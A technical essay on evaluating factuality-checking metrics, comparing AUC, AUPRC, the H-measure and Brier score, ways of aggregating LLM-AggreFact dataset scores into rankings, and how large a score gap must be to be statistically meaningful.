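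Opitz suggests that metrics whose scores vary widely, with many near 0 or 1, are harder to calibrate. Metrics that did worse when he switched from AUC to accuracy had an average variance of 0.12, against 0.05 for those that did better. But the two that dropped most, BLEURT and BARTScore, had variances of only 0.03 and 0.01, so high variance can't be the main explanation.

Accuracy improved when the labels came from the dataset being tested. When Opitz fitted the curve on 80 percent of a dataset and tested it on the rest, average accuracy over the eleven metrics rose from 64.0 to 72.3 percent, close to the average AUC of 73.9 percent. Opitz calls the AUC optimistic because it is close to accuracy only in this easiest setting. The comparison is a little misleading, since AUC and accuracy measure different things and, as the bell-curve example shows, an AUC can exceed the best possible balanced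 accuracy by several points. But the AUC is a better guide for users who can label some of their own text than for those who must borrow a threshold.

### The precision-recall alternative

When classes are unequal, many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots precision, the share of accepted claims that are consistent, against recall, another name for TPR. Researchers often calculate the area by setting the threshold at each consistent claim's score in turn and averaging the resulting precisions. For the six claims, these precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the area is 80.6 percent.

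Replacing each inconsistent claim with ten identical copies leaves the AUC at 77.8 percent, but the precisions become 1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the AUPRC falls to 46.6 percent. The AUPRC also depends on which class is positive. For the original six claims, it is 86.7 percent when "inconsistent" is the positive class.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes the difference clear. With p as the share of consistent claims,

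AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of all claims accepted)

Both averages use the scores of the consistent claims as thresholds. Dividing by the share of claims accepted gives false positives more weight at high thresholds, where that share is small. Swapping two neighbouring claims that are in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top.

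The choice should therefore depend on whether mistakes near the top of the ranking matter more, which class imbalance alone doesn't determine. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and the AUPRC for tasks such as choosing a few drug candidates for expensive tests, where false positives at the top are costly. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

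The AUPRC would suit a team whose reviewers read only the most suspicious claims, provided that "inconsistent" is the positive class and the test set resembles the team's own text. It is a poor choice for averaging over a collection of datasets, because the score expected from random guessing differs between them. With "consistent" as the positive class, guessing would get about 10 percent on MNBM and 82 percent on SummEval.

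Pooling the datasets before computing the AUPRC would cause another problem. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the single correction that most improves the AUPRC is within the group with more positive examples. Developers might therefore gain most on a pooled benchmark by improving their metrics on datasets where nearly everything is consistent.

### Hand's objection

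The AUC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that when two ROC curves cross, the one with the larger area may be worse over almost the whole range that matters. For example, a service that can accept at most 10 percent of inconsistent claims uses only the leftmost tenth of the curve. Crossing is common, especially between similar classifiers. Hand cites a 1998 comparison in which a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

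His main objection concerns the costs of errors. Let c be the cost of accepting an inconsistent claim and 1 − c the cost of rejecting a consistent one. The expected cost per claim is

cost = c × (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) + (1 − c) × p × (1 − TPR)

A user who knows c can choose the threshold with the lowest loss. If the scores are accurate probabilities of consistency, that threshold is c itself. A user who is unsure about c can find the lowest loss for each plausible value and average the results, weighted by how likely each value is.

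Hand shows that an average of this kind equals 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC) when the weights come from the metric's own scores. If a metric often gives scores near 0.9, its average heavily weights cases where accepting an inconsistent claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a consistent one. If another metric's scores cluster around 0.5, its average mostly weights cases where the two errors are equally bad. But the harm done by a false summary doesn't depend on which program checked it. Hand compares using the AUC to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

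Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) suggests default weights that are highest where c equals p. If 90 percent of claims are consistent, accepting an inconsistent claim at that point is again nine times as bad as rejecting a consistent one. The cost there equals 2p(1 − p) × (1 − balanced accuracy), so the default gives the most weight to the same trade-off as balanced accuracy.

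Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on users always finding the best threshold for their costs, which they consider too optimistic. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen claim. In a large dataset, the average balanced accuracy over all such thresholds is

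average balanced accuracy = ¼ + AUC / 2

The formula is the same for every metric and doesn't involve costs that vary between metrics. A perfect metric would average only 75 percent, because many of the thresholds are bad. The seven rows of the six-claim table average 61.9 percent, slightly below the formula's 63.9 because the table has so few claims.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept that this derivation is correct but find the assumption behind it strange. If the threshold doesn't depend on the costs, a user might as well choose the one that is best for the average cost. Treating every position in the ranking as an equally likely threshold is also a strong assumption, and most people who report an AUC don't know they are making it.

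Both sides accept that the AUC is a sound measure of how well scores separate two classes, but they disagree about whether it also measures the quality of decisions. For factuality metrics that decide on each claim separately, Hand's side has the better argument, because developers choose their thresholds and the costs depend on the application. Even Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), on the other side, advise comparing expected losses using the method of choosing a threshold that fits what the user knows.

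If the costs are uncertain, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and its label (1 for consistent, 0 for inconsistent). Lower is better. The Brier score for the six claims is 0.205, while scoring every claim 0.5 would give 0.25. If a user treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at c, the Brier score is proportional to the average cost over all values of c. The paper also offers a version limited to a plausible range of costs. Unlike the AUC, both versions penalise a metric that ranks claims well but whose scores are misleading as probabilities.

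If a team has time to check only a fixed share of claims, whether it checks one claim depends on the scores of the others. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, agree that the AUC treats all classifiers alike in this situation. But the AUC still gives equal weight to checking 5 percent of claims and checking 90 percent. A team that knows it can check 5 percent should measure how many errors each metric puts in that 5 percent.

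## How should scores from unlike datasets be combined?

Testing a factuality metric on several datasets gives one score per dataset, and a leaderboard has to combine those scores to rank the metrics. LLM-AggreFact averages balanced accuracy across eleven datasets. In November 2026, the top two metrics differed by 0.06 points on that average, and several other reasonable ways of combining the same scores put the runner-up first.

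### Five methods and the questions they answer

In the formulas below, s_d is a metric's balanced accuracy on dataset d, n_d is the number of claims in that dataset, and D is the number of datasets. The leaderboard uses the unweighted mean:

unweighted mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_D) / D

The arithmetic mean of a metric's scores on each dataset estimates how well the metric would do on a dataset drawn at random from the collection. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on benchmark rankings, calls ranking by this mean the prevailing approach and traces it to "unspoken utilitarian principles". For example, the FACTS Score from Google DeepMind (2025) averages a language model's accuracy over four factuality benchmarks.

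A mean weighted by size gives each dataset influence in proportion to its claims:

weighted mean = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n_D s_D) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_D)

Pooling all the examples into one score suits a user whose text has the same mix of tasks as the collection. For LLM-AggreFact, 56 percent of the user's text would have to resemble RAGTruth. Each dataset's share presumably reflects how much text its team was able to label rather than what people need to check.

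Pooling treats all the claims as one large dataset. With P_d consistent and N_d inconsistent claims in each dataset, of which the metric gets TP_d and TN_d right,

pooled balanced accuracy = ½ × (sum of TP_d / sum of P_d + sum of TN_d / sum of N_d)

Pooled balanced accuracy measures how well one set of verdicts separates consistent from inconsistent claims across all tasks. It differs from the weighted mean because a dataset can have a large share of one class and a small share of the other. RAGTruth, for example, has 66 percent of LLM-AggreFact's consistent claims but only 20 percent of the inconsistent ones. Pooling can therefore inflate the score of a program with no skill on any single dataset, as it can with the AUC. A program that accepted every RAGTruth claim and rejected all others would have a pooled balanced accuracy of 73 percent.

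The mean rank ignores margins. On each dataset the best metric gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on:

mean rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_D) / D

A metric's average rank across datasets shows how regularly it beats its competitors. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each position, produces the same order. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the mean win rate, the average share of competitors that a metric beats, also produces this order if there are no ties.

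Finally, one can count the datasets on which a metric outperforms all the others, or just one particular alternative. The second count shows on how many tasks the metric is the better choice of the two.

### The standings in November 2026

The table compares the leading checkers under these methods. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, splits a claim into parts, asks two or three commercial models about them, and combines the answers by fixed rules. The other six, all decision models, had the highest averages on the leaderboard when Hobbs and Hinson checked it on 15 November. They are nimble-v4-max and nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs), Clef (Cloudflare), Decider (Perplexity), Jev (TypeSafe) and d1-ultra (Liquid AI). The figures come from recombining the published scores for each dataset, and a tie for first place counts as half a win.

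| Checker | Unweighted mean | Weighted by claims | Mean without AggreFact-CNN | Mean rank of seven | Datasets won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GauntletScore | 79.51 | 82.8 | 79.82 | 3.45 | 3 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.45 | 84.1 | 80.64 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Clef | 79.05 | 82.2 | 80.22 | 3.68 | 2 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.73 | 83.1 | 80.05 | 4.32 | 1.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.70 | 82.0 | 79.85 | 4.27 | 1 |
| d1-ultra | 78.47 | 83.2 | 79.93 | 4.36 | 1 |
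| nimble-v4 | 77.76 | 82.4 | 78.76 | 4.91 | 0 |

GauntletScore has the highest unweighted mean and wins the most datasets, while nimble-v4-max leads on the other three measures. Weighting by claims drops GauntletScore to fourth and lifts d1-ultra from sixth to second, mostly because of their scores on RAGTruth. Leaving out the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN drops GauntletScore to sixth.

The scores for each dataset show why. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven checkers. Reader A is one of the decision models inside GauntletScore, but its scores here come from Hobbs and Hinson's tests of it alone.

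| Dataset | Claims | GauntletScore | nimble-v4-max | Reader A alone | Range of the seven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 63.9–76.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 75.0–78.6 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 726 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 72.4–75.3 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 772 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 79.7–83.7 |
| WiCE | 358 | 81.9 | 87.1 | 85.8 | 81.9–87.1 |
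| REVEAL | 1,710 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 88.6–91.6 |
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 73.5 | 71.4–78.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 77.0–80.9 |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 59.0–60.6 |
| LFQA | 1,911 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 84.9 | 82.7–89.3 |
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 85.8 | 87.0–90.5 |

GauntletScore beats nimble-v4-max on six datasets and loses on five. Its lead of almost nine points on AggreFact-CNN is slightly larger than its net loss across the other datasets. If AggreFact-CNN counted 92 percent as much as each of the other datasets, nimble-v4-max would be ahead overall.

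Even the choice of what counts as one dataset can change the leader. If AggreFact's two halves counted as one dataset, and TofuEval's two as another, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.3 to 80.2. There is no obvious reason to prefer eleven datasets to nine, and a gap of 0.06 points is far smaller than the sampling error.

### One dataset behind half of a lead

GauntletScore averages 1.66 points more than Reader A alone across the eleven datasets. AggreFact-CNN accounts for 9.33 points, or 51 percent, of the total net gain of 18.31 points. On the other ten datasets, the average lead is 0.90 points.

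That gain of 9.33 points depends on very few claims. AggreFact-CNN has 501 consistent claims and 57 inconsistent ones. GauntletScore caught 33 of the inconsistent claims and Reader A caught 21, but GauntletScore accepted only 476 of the consistent claims, while Reader A accepted 488. Each therefore got 509 of the 558 claims right. GauntletScore comes out ahead because balanced accuracy gives each inconsistent claim almost nine times the weight of a consistent one.

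Averaging over datasets also weights claims differently by dataset. Catching one more inconsistent claim raises the overall mean by 0.08 points if the claim is in AggreFact-CNN, which is more than the gap between the top two checkers, but by less than 0.004 points if it is in RAGTruth.

Hobbs and Hinson publish TPR and TNR for each dataset, which makes it possible to compare the two checkers by pooling as well.

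| Method | GauntletScore | Reader A alone | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unweighted mean | 79.5 | 77.9 | +1.7 |
| Mean without AggreFact-CNN | 79.8 | 78.9 | +0.9 |
| Weighted by claims | 82.8 | 81.0 | +1.8 |
| Pooled balanced accuracy | 82.5 | 81.9 | +0.6 |
| Pooled plain accuracy | 82.3 | 86.3 | −4.0 |

The last row reverses the order because Reader A correctly accepts almost 1,200 more of RAGTruth's consistent claims than GauntletScore does. Pooled balanced accuracy also shrinks GauntletScore's lead, because RAGTruth supplies most of the consistent claims, on which GauntletScore is weaker, and only a fifth of the inconsistent claims, on which it is stronger.

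GauntletScore seems better than Reader A at balanced accuracy, since it scores higher on every version of that measure. The size of its lead depends on how the scores are combined, and news summaries contribute more to the published lead of 1.66 points than a reader would expect from an average over 29,320 claims.

### When some datasets are harder than others

All seven checkers score about 60 percent on ExpertQA and about 90 percent on REVEAL. This difference alone doesn't make the ranking unfair, because a hard dataset lowers every checker's average, and the order stays the same if it lowers them all equally.

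But the average then describes neither dataset. When multiplied by Youden's J, a true ten-point gap between two text generators shrinks to about two points on ExpertQA and about eight on REVEAL, while an average of 79.5 would imply about six. Anyone who relied on the average when checking answers like those in ExpertQA would badly overestimate what the checker could detect.

Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons over time. In 2024, *MiniCheck* reported that GPT-4 averaged 75.3 percent on the ten original datasets. The average of 79.45 percent for nimble-v4-max also includes RAGTruth, which is easier than most of the others. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.35 percent, so about a quarter of its apparent improvement over GPT-4 comes from adding RAGTruth.

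A dataset has more effect on the ranking when the checkers' scores on it are further apart. The seven checkers differ by at most 1.6 points on ExpertQA, so that dataset can change the gap between two averages by no more than 0.15 points. On AggreFact-CNN they differ by up to 12.5 points, which can change the gap by up to 1.1 points, over seven times as much, even though both datasets have the same weight in the average.

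Scores on ExpertQA have also hardly changed in two years. The 18 models in *MiniCheck* scored between 52.2 and 60.0 percent, and the best of the seven current checkers scores 60.6. On WiCE, the best score rose from 80.4 to 87.1. A single average hides the fact that checkers are improving on WiCE but seem to be stuck on ExpertQA.

### Ranks in place of scores

Twenty years ago, machine-learning researchers rarely averaged results over datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) examined five years of ICML papers that compared classifiers and found that at most 10 percent in any year reported such averages. Demšar assumed that most researchers thought them meaningless. Error rates on medical records and mushroom species, for example, may not be comparable. He also warned that an outstanding result on one dataset can compensate for poor results on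 most others. This largely describes GauntletScore's position on the leaderboard, although its other results are only slightly behind.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, proposed combining ranks instead of scores. Their small example has three systems and six tasks, and lower scores are better. System A has the best total, 16.72, and C the worst, 20.23. But scores are between 10 and 15 on one task and between 0 and 5 on the others, so the task with the larger scores largely determines the totals. C comes first on three of the six tasks, and adding up ranks puts it ahead of A and B.

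The change was smaller on real leaderboards. Colombo and colleagues re-ranked 105 systems on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. The new order had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the old one, and the same system remained first. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the correlation was 0.82, and the system that came third by mean score came sixth by ranks.

The argument from unequal scales applies most clearly to benchmarks that mix different measures. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, uses mean ranks for this reason. It first averages each measure over the datasets in a task, then ranks the models, so a task with many datasets doesn't dominate. LLM-AggreFact needs ranks less because it uses balanced accuracy for every dataset, so guessing always scores 50 percent and perfect performance 100. Demšar himself makes an exception for related problems,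 such as text-mining tasks with similar properties. Tasks that check claims against documents seem similar enough for an average to be meaningful.

Ranks also discard the size of the differences between scores. On ExpertQA, Decider ranks first and Clef seventh, with a difference of 1.6 points. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore and d1-ultra are also six ranks apart, but the difference is 12.5 points. If the small differences on ExpertQA are mostly noise, ranking gives that noise as much weight as a real difference.

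More awkwardly, the order of two metrics by mean rank can depend on which others are in the table. Among all seven checkers, nimble-v4-max has a better mean rank than GauntletScore. If only the top three by unweighted mean were ranked, GauntletScore would be ahead, by 1.91 to 1.95. Part of the reason is nimble-v4, which scores below the larger nimble-v4-max on ten of the eleven datasets but below GauntletScore on only seven. A company could in principle improve a model's position by mean rank by also submitting a weaker version of it. *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2016) discusses inconsistencies in significance tests that rely on mean ranks.

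Colombo and colleagues regard the Borda count as an approximation to a better rule, the Kemeny consensus. This is the order that disagrees least with the orders on the individual datasets:

Kemeny consensus = the order σ that minimises K(σ, σ₁) + K(σ, σ₂) + … + K(σ, σ_D)

Here σ_d is the order on dataset d, and K counts the pairs of metrics that two orders rank differently. The paper uses the Borda count because the Kemeny consensus is hard to find with many systems. But seven metrics have only 5,040 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.

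A metric that beats every rival on a majority of datasets always comes first in the Kemeny consensus. GauntletScore beats nimble-v4-max, Clef and d1-ultra by six datasets to five and the others by seven to four, so it comes first. The approximation therefore gives a different winner from the Kemeny rule itself. The remaining order is nimble-v4-max, Clef, Jev, Decider, d1-ultra and nimble-v4. This matches the order of their unweighted means, except that Jev and Decider, whose means differ by 0.03 points, are swapped. The top of the order is also fragile, because GauntletScore's majority over Clef depends on a lead of 0.09 points on FactCheck-GPT.

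Lower in the ranking, the majority results form a cycle. Jev beats Decider on six of the eleven datasets, Decider beats nimble-v4 on seven, and nimble-v4 beats Jev on six. Any order of these three will therefore place one above another that beats it on most datasets. Economists have long known about such cycles. *Beyond Arrow* explains Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining rankings can have all the properties one would want for every possible pattern of rankings. Some patterns do allow a coherent result, and the paper gives benchmark designers a test based on the conditions for this.

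For LLM-AggreFact, the unweighted mean still looks like the best single default. It reflects how far apart two checkers score on each dataset, and adding other checkers can't change their order. Ranks would make more sense if the datasets used different measures.

### Old summaries and new ones

A score that combines different kinds of text within one dataset can hide as much. In AggreFact, Tang and colleagues grouped news summaries by the system that wrote them and tested metrics on each group separately. The first group came from the oldest systems, such as pointer-generator networks; the second from early systems based on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models; and the third from newer systems such as BART, PEGASUS and T5.

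The table shows balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail summaries. The last column averages the three groups, weighted by their number of test summaries.

| Metric | Oldest systems (2,166) | Early Transformers (375) | Newest systems (559) | All, weighted by size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 76.2 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 75.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
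| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 71.7 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 64.8 |

The five metrics other than ChatGPT averaged 74.1 percent on the oldest systems and 63.7 percent on the newest. The combined column shows little of this drop because 70 percent of the summaries come from the oldest systems. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to newer systems making subtler mistakes than the obvious ones, such as repetition, that older systems made.

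The combined scores could also have led someone to choose the wrong metric. QAFactEval is almost 11 points ahead of QuestEval overall but two points behind on the newest summaries. That last comparison is uncertain because Polytope has only 34 test summaries, but QuestEval was also ahead with a single threshold.

Scores on XSum did not fall in this way. QAFactEval scored 60.5 percent on summaries by the oldest systems and 65.9 percent on those by the newest, while SummaC-Conv scored 67.5 and 67.0 percent. The age of a system therefore doesn't predict how hard its errors are to find. But the grouping does show that much of the progress on earlier benchmarks came from catching errors that current systems no longer made. Tang and colleagues recommended testing metrics on text from the best available generators. Even the newest group, the only one in LLM-AggreFact, is now old, so the AggreFact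 scores on the leaderboard presumably need the same caution.

### Metrics that have seen the benchmark's data

Averaging scores across datasets treats them all as measures of the same thing. They aren't if a metric's developers trained it on labels from one of the datasets, because its score on that dataset partly reflects that training.

DAE's developers, for example, trained the metric on XSumFaith, whose labelled summaries include some by the two older groups of systems. Tang and colleagues therefore kept only its XSum score for summaries by the newest group. It was the best metric on those summaries, but the worst of the five on CNN/DailyMail summaries by the same systems. Its training data did not include the newest XSum summaries, but learning from human labels on other XSum summaries probably still helped.

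Leaving out a tainted score is right, but the metrics' averages then cover different sets of scores and aren't comparable. The plain average of DAE's four remaining scores is 67.5 percent. SummaC-ZS averages 62.8 over all six combinations of news collection and age group, which makes DAE look almost five points better. On the four combinations that both have, SummaC-ZS is half a point ahead. Its overall average is lower because it includes the two combinations missing from DAE's, which were hard for SummaC-ZS. *TRUE* avoided this problem by leaving the affected datasets out of every metric's average.

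*MiniCheck* avoided the problem differently, by generating 14,000 training examples with GPT-4 and adding 21,000 from ANLI, a general entailment dataset. It used these because human-labelled examples of real errors were scarce and most were meant only for testing.

Developers may also deliberately train on a benchmark to top its ranking. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets this would take under different methods of combining scores. They treat datasets as voters and models as candidates, so training on a dataset resembles bribing a voter to put one candidate first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, a typical model would have to train on 13 tasks to rank first by mean score and 22 to rank first by mean win rate. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 57 subjects, the figures were 16 for mean score and 44.5 for mean win rate.

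The contrast is similar on LLM-AggreFact. Suppose a developer trained a copy of nimble-v4, which is last of the seven, on the test labels of AggreFact-CNN. If its score there rose from 67.8 to just over 87 percent, it would have the highest unweighted mean, even with no improvement on any other dataset. It would need to come first on at least four datasets to get the best mean rank. This is the best argument for using ranks on a leaderboard whose test labels are public, though people can manipulate ranks too, by adding weak entries.

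### One number or the whole table

Some decisions need a single number. Someone who wants one checker for many tasks, for example, can reasonably choose it by its average score over varied datasets. A fixed formula also stops vendors from choosing the one that favors them. Given the standings above, GauntletScore's makers could truthfully advertise the unweighted mean or its head-to-head wins, and Bespoke Labs could just as truthfully advertise the weighted mean, the mean rank or the average without AggreFact-CNN.

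The argument for reporting the score on every dataset is that few users have a task that resembles the average. Six of the seven checkers come first, or tie for first, on at least one dataset. Tang and colleagues found no metric that was best across both news collections and all types of error, and they advise choosing a metric for the task at hand.

Current models show the same variation outside LLM-AggreFact. Liu and colleagues tested six judges on five types of error. The decision model gpt-6-luna was the best of the six at detecting fabricated facts (82.7 percent balanced accuracy) and the worst at detecting statements that the supplied source doesn't support (64.0 percent). Its average over the five types would be 69.1 percent, a poor estimate of either score. Perplexity's model beat jev by 9.3 points at detecting violated instructions but by only 0.1 at detecting unsupported statements.

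A table has limits too, because a score also depends on how the tester used the dataset. On HADTest, where a model inserted the errors, all six of Liu and colleagues' judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabricated facts than on contradicted ones. They showed no consistent difference on FAVABench, where models made the errors unprompted. Clef scores 87.3 percent on RAGTruth on the leaderboard but 68.2 percent in Liu and colleagues' test, which used whole responses, a different prompt and possibly a different version of the model.

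A leaderboard can reasonably use the unweighted mean as its headline score if it also reports the TPR, the TNR and the number of claims in each class for every dataset. LLM-AggreFact already lists each model's size, which matters to anyone paying for the computation. The 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 averages 1.7 points less than the 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max. Well over half of that gap comes from LFQA and ClaimVerify, two datasets of answers to questions, so someone checking summaries would lose far fewer points by choosing the smaller model.

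With such a table, users can weight each dataset by how much of their own text resembles it, instead of using the leaderboard's equal weights. An editor who checks only Wikipedia citations would give WiCE all the weight. GauntletScore ranks first on the leaderboard's measure but last of the seven on WiCE, where it rejects 29 percent of the statements that their sources support.

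## How large must a difference between two metrics be to mean anything?

GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 points over nimble-v4-max comes from one set of 29,320 claims. Another set of similar claims would give both metrics slightly different scores and could easily reverse their order. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies between such sets. Adding 1.96 standard errors to a metric's score and subtracting them from it gives the two ends of a 95 percent confidence interval. For about 95 test sets in 100, that interval would contain the score the metric would get on an unlimited supply of similar claims.

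### The rarer class limits the precision

Balanced accuracy is half the sum of two shares, TPR and TNR. The variance of a share (its standard error squared) is share × (1 − share) / number of claims, provided the claims are independent of each other. With P consistent and N inconsistent claims,

standard error = ½ × √[TPR × (1 − TPR) / P + TNR × (1 − TNR) / N]

The class with fewer claims usually contributes the larger term.

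SummaC's test split of SummEval has 850 summaries, about 770 consistent and 80 inconsistent. If a metric has a TPR and a TNR of 80 percent, the variance is 0.0002 for the rate measured on consistent summaries and 0.0020 for the rate measured on inconsistent ones. The metric's balanced accuracy then has a standard error of 2.35 points and a 95 percent interval of ±4.6 points. The 80 inconsistent summaries account for 91 percent of the variance, so labelling another 80 of them would narrow the interval to ±3.4 points, while labelling another 770 consistent ones would narrow it only to ±4.5.

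For an unweighted mean over D datasets, the squared errors add up:

standard error of the mean = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_D²) / D

The table applies both formulas to the class counts and error rates that Hobbs and Hinson published for GauntletScore.

| Dataset | Consistent | Inconsistent | Standard error (points) | Share of the mean's variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 501 | 57 | 3.3 | 33% |
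| WiCE | 111 | 247 | 2.3 | 16% |
| TofuEval, interviews | 554 | 172 | 2.0 | 12% |
| TofuEval, meetings | 622 | 150 | 1.9 | 11% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 285 | 273 | 1.8 | 10% |
| ClaimVerify | 789 | 299 | 1.5 | 7% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 376 | 1,190 | 1.2 | 5% |
| ExpertQA | 2,971 | 731 | 1.0 | 3% |
| LFQA | 1,121 | 790 | 0.7 | 2% |
| REVEAL | 400 | 1,310 | 0.7 | 1% |
| RAGTruth | 15,102 | 1,269 | 0.4 | 1% |

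The standard error of the mean is 0.52 points, which gives an interval of 78.49 to 80.53. Hobbs and Hinson's interval, from the resampling method described below, is 78.47 to 80.53. AggreFact-CNN and WiCE contain 3 percent of the claims but account for half the variance. Doubling the size of RAGTruth, the largest dataset, would barely change the interval.

A tester can save money by scoring a small sample balanced between consistent and inconsistent claims. To compare GauntletScore with Reader C, the slowest and most expensive of its three models, Hobbs and Hinson drew 272 claims from each dataset, as close to half consistent and half inconsistent as the dataset allowed. By the formula, GauntletScore's average has a margin of about ±1.4 points on that sample and ±1.0 on the full split, which is ten times as large. A random tenth of every dataset would have given about ±3.2. GauntletScore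 led Reader C by 0.37 points on the sample, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.37, so the test didn't show which was better.

### The paired bootstrap

Most comparisons of factuality metrics use resampling instead of a formula. A paired bootstrap on a collection of datasets works as follows:

1. Run both metrics on the same claims and record every verdict.
2. From each dataset, draw as many claims as it contains, at random and with replacement. Some claims will appear several times in the draw and others not at all.
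3. Calculate both metrics' averages on this draw and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the differences. The middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The comparison is paired because both metrics get the same draw. If a hard claim turns up three times, it lowers both scores, and much of the bad luck cancels out in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the corresponding formula:

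standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two metrics' results, and it is high if they are wrong about the same claims. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore and Reader A gave different verdicts on only 30 of the 558 claims, so the gap between them comes entirely from those 30.

Across all eleven datasets, GauntletScore leads Reader A by 1.66 points, with a paired interval of 0.80 to 2.53, or about ±0.87. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval to ±1.43, and the tester would need 2.7 times as many claims to make up for the lost precision. Without AggreFact-CNN, the lead is 0.90 points. The paired interval, 0.14 to 1.66, still excludes zero, but the unpaired interval would run from about −0.4 to 2.2 and include it.

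So two metrics can differ significantly even if their separate intervals overlap. Reader A's interval is roughly 76.9 to 78.9, which overlaps GauntletScore's. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, names no best method on any dataset because the top method's interval always overlapped another method's. That was cautious, because a paired test might have separated some of them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, warns that its intervals are not pairwise tests. It also resamples the two classes separately, which keeps the number of rare examples the same in every draw.

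### How three papers tested their results

Laban and colleagues used the bootstrap to compare each of their two SummaC metrics with the best earlier metric on each dataset. Running several tests raises the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. On SummEval, SummaC-Conv's lead of 9.2 points over QuestEval was significant, but SummaC-ZS's lead of 6.2 points was not. This fits the formula, which gives an unpaired margin of about ±7 points for those differences.

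The result on XSumFaith is more surprising. SummaC-Conv led by only 3.1 points, and about 128 of the 1,250 test summaries are consistent. If each metric's TPR and TNR were equal, the unpaired margin of error would be about ±6 points. The lead could still be significant if the metrics erred on mostly the same summaries or accepted nearly all the consistent ones, but it deserves less confidence than the result on SummEval.

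*MiniCheck* used a paired bootstrap with 1,000 resamples and marked, for each dataset, all the systems it could not distinguish from the best. It gave no interval for the averages, although its main claim is that MiniCheck-FT5 performs about as well as GPT-4, which scored 0.6 points higher on average. At GauntletScore's error rates, an average over those ten datasets has a margin of about ±1.1 points, so the gap could well be chance. But a real gap of a point or more would also fit the data, so the result supports the claim only weakly.

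Hobbs and Hinson used 10,000 paired resamples. Using more resamples locates the ends of the interval more precisely, but it can't make up for a shortage of claims. Since GauntletScore's interval contains nimble-v4-max's score of 79.45, they call the two systems statistically indistinguishable. The conclusion is right, though they treat 79.45 as if it had no error. A paired test would need nimble-v4-max's verdict on every claim, but the leaderboard shows only its scores. If the two checkers' results are as strongly correlated as those of GauntletScore and Reader A, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about ±0.9 points, roughly 14 times the gap.

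*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, reports the smallest difference it could detect with 80 percent probability. The same measure for a paired test on LLM-AggreFact would be about 1.2 points. Detecting a true gap of 0.06 points with the same probability would take more than 400 times as many claims in every dataset.

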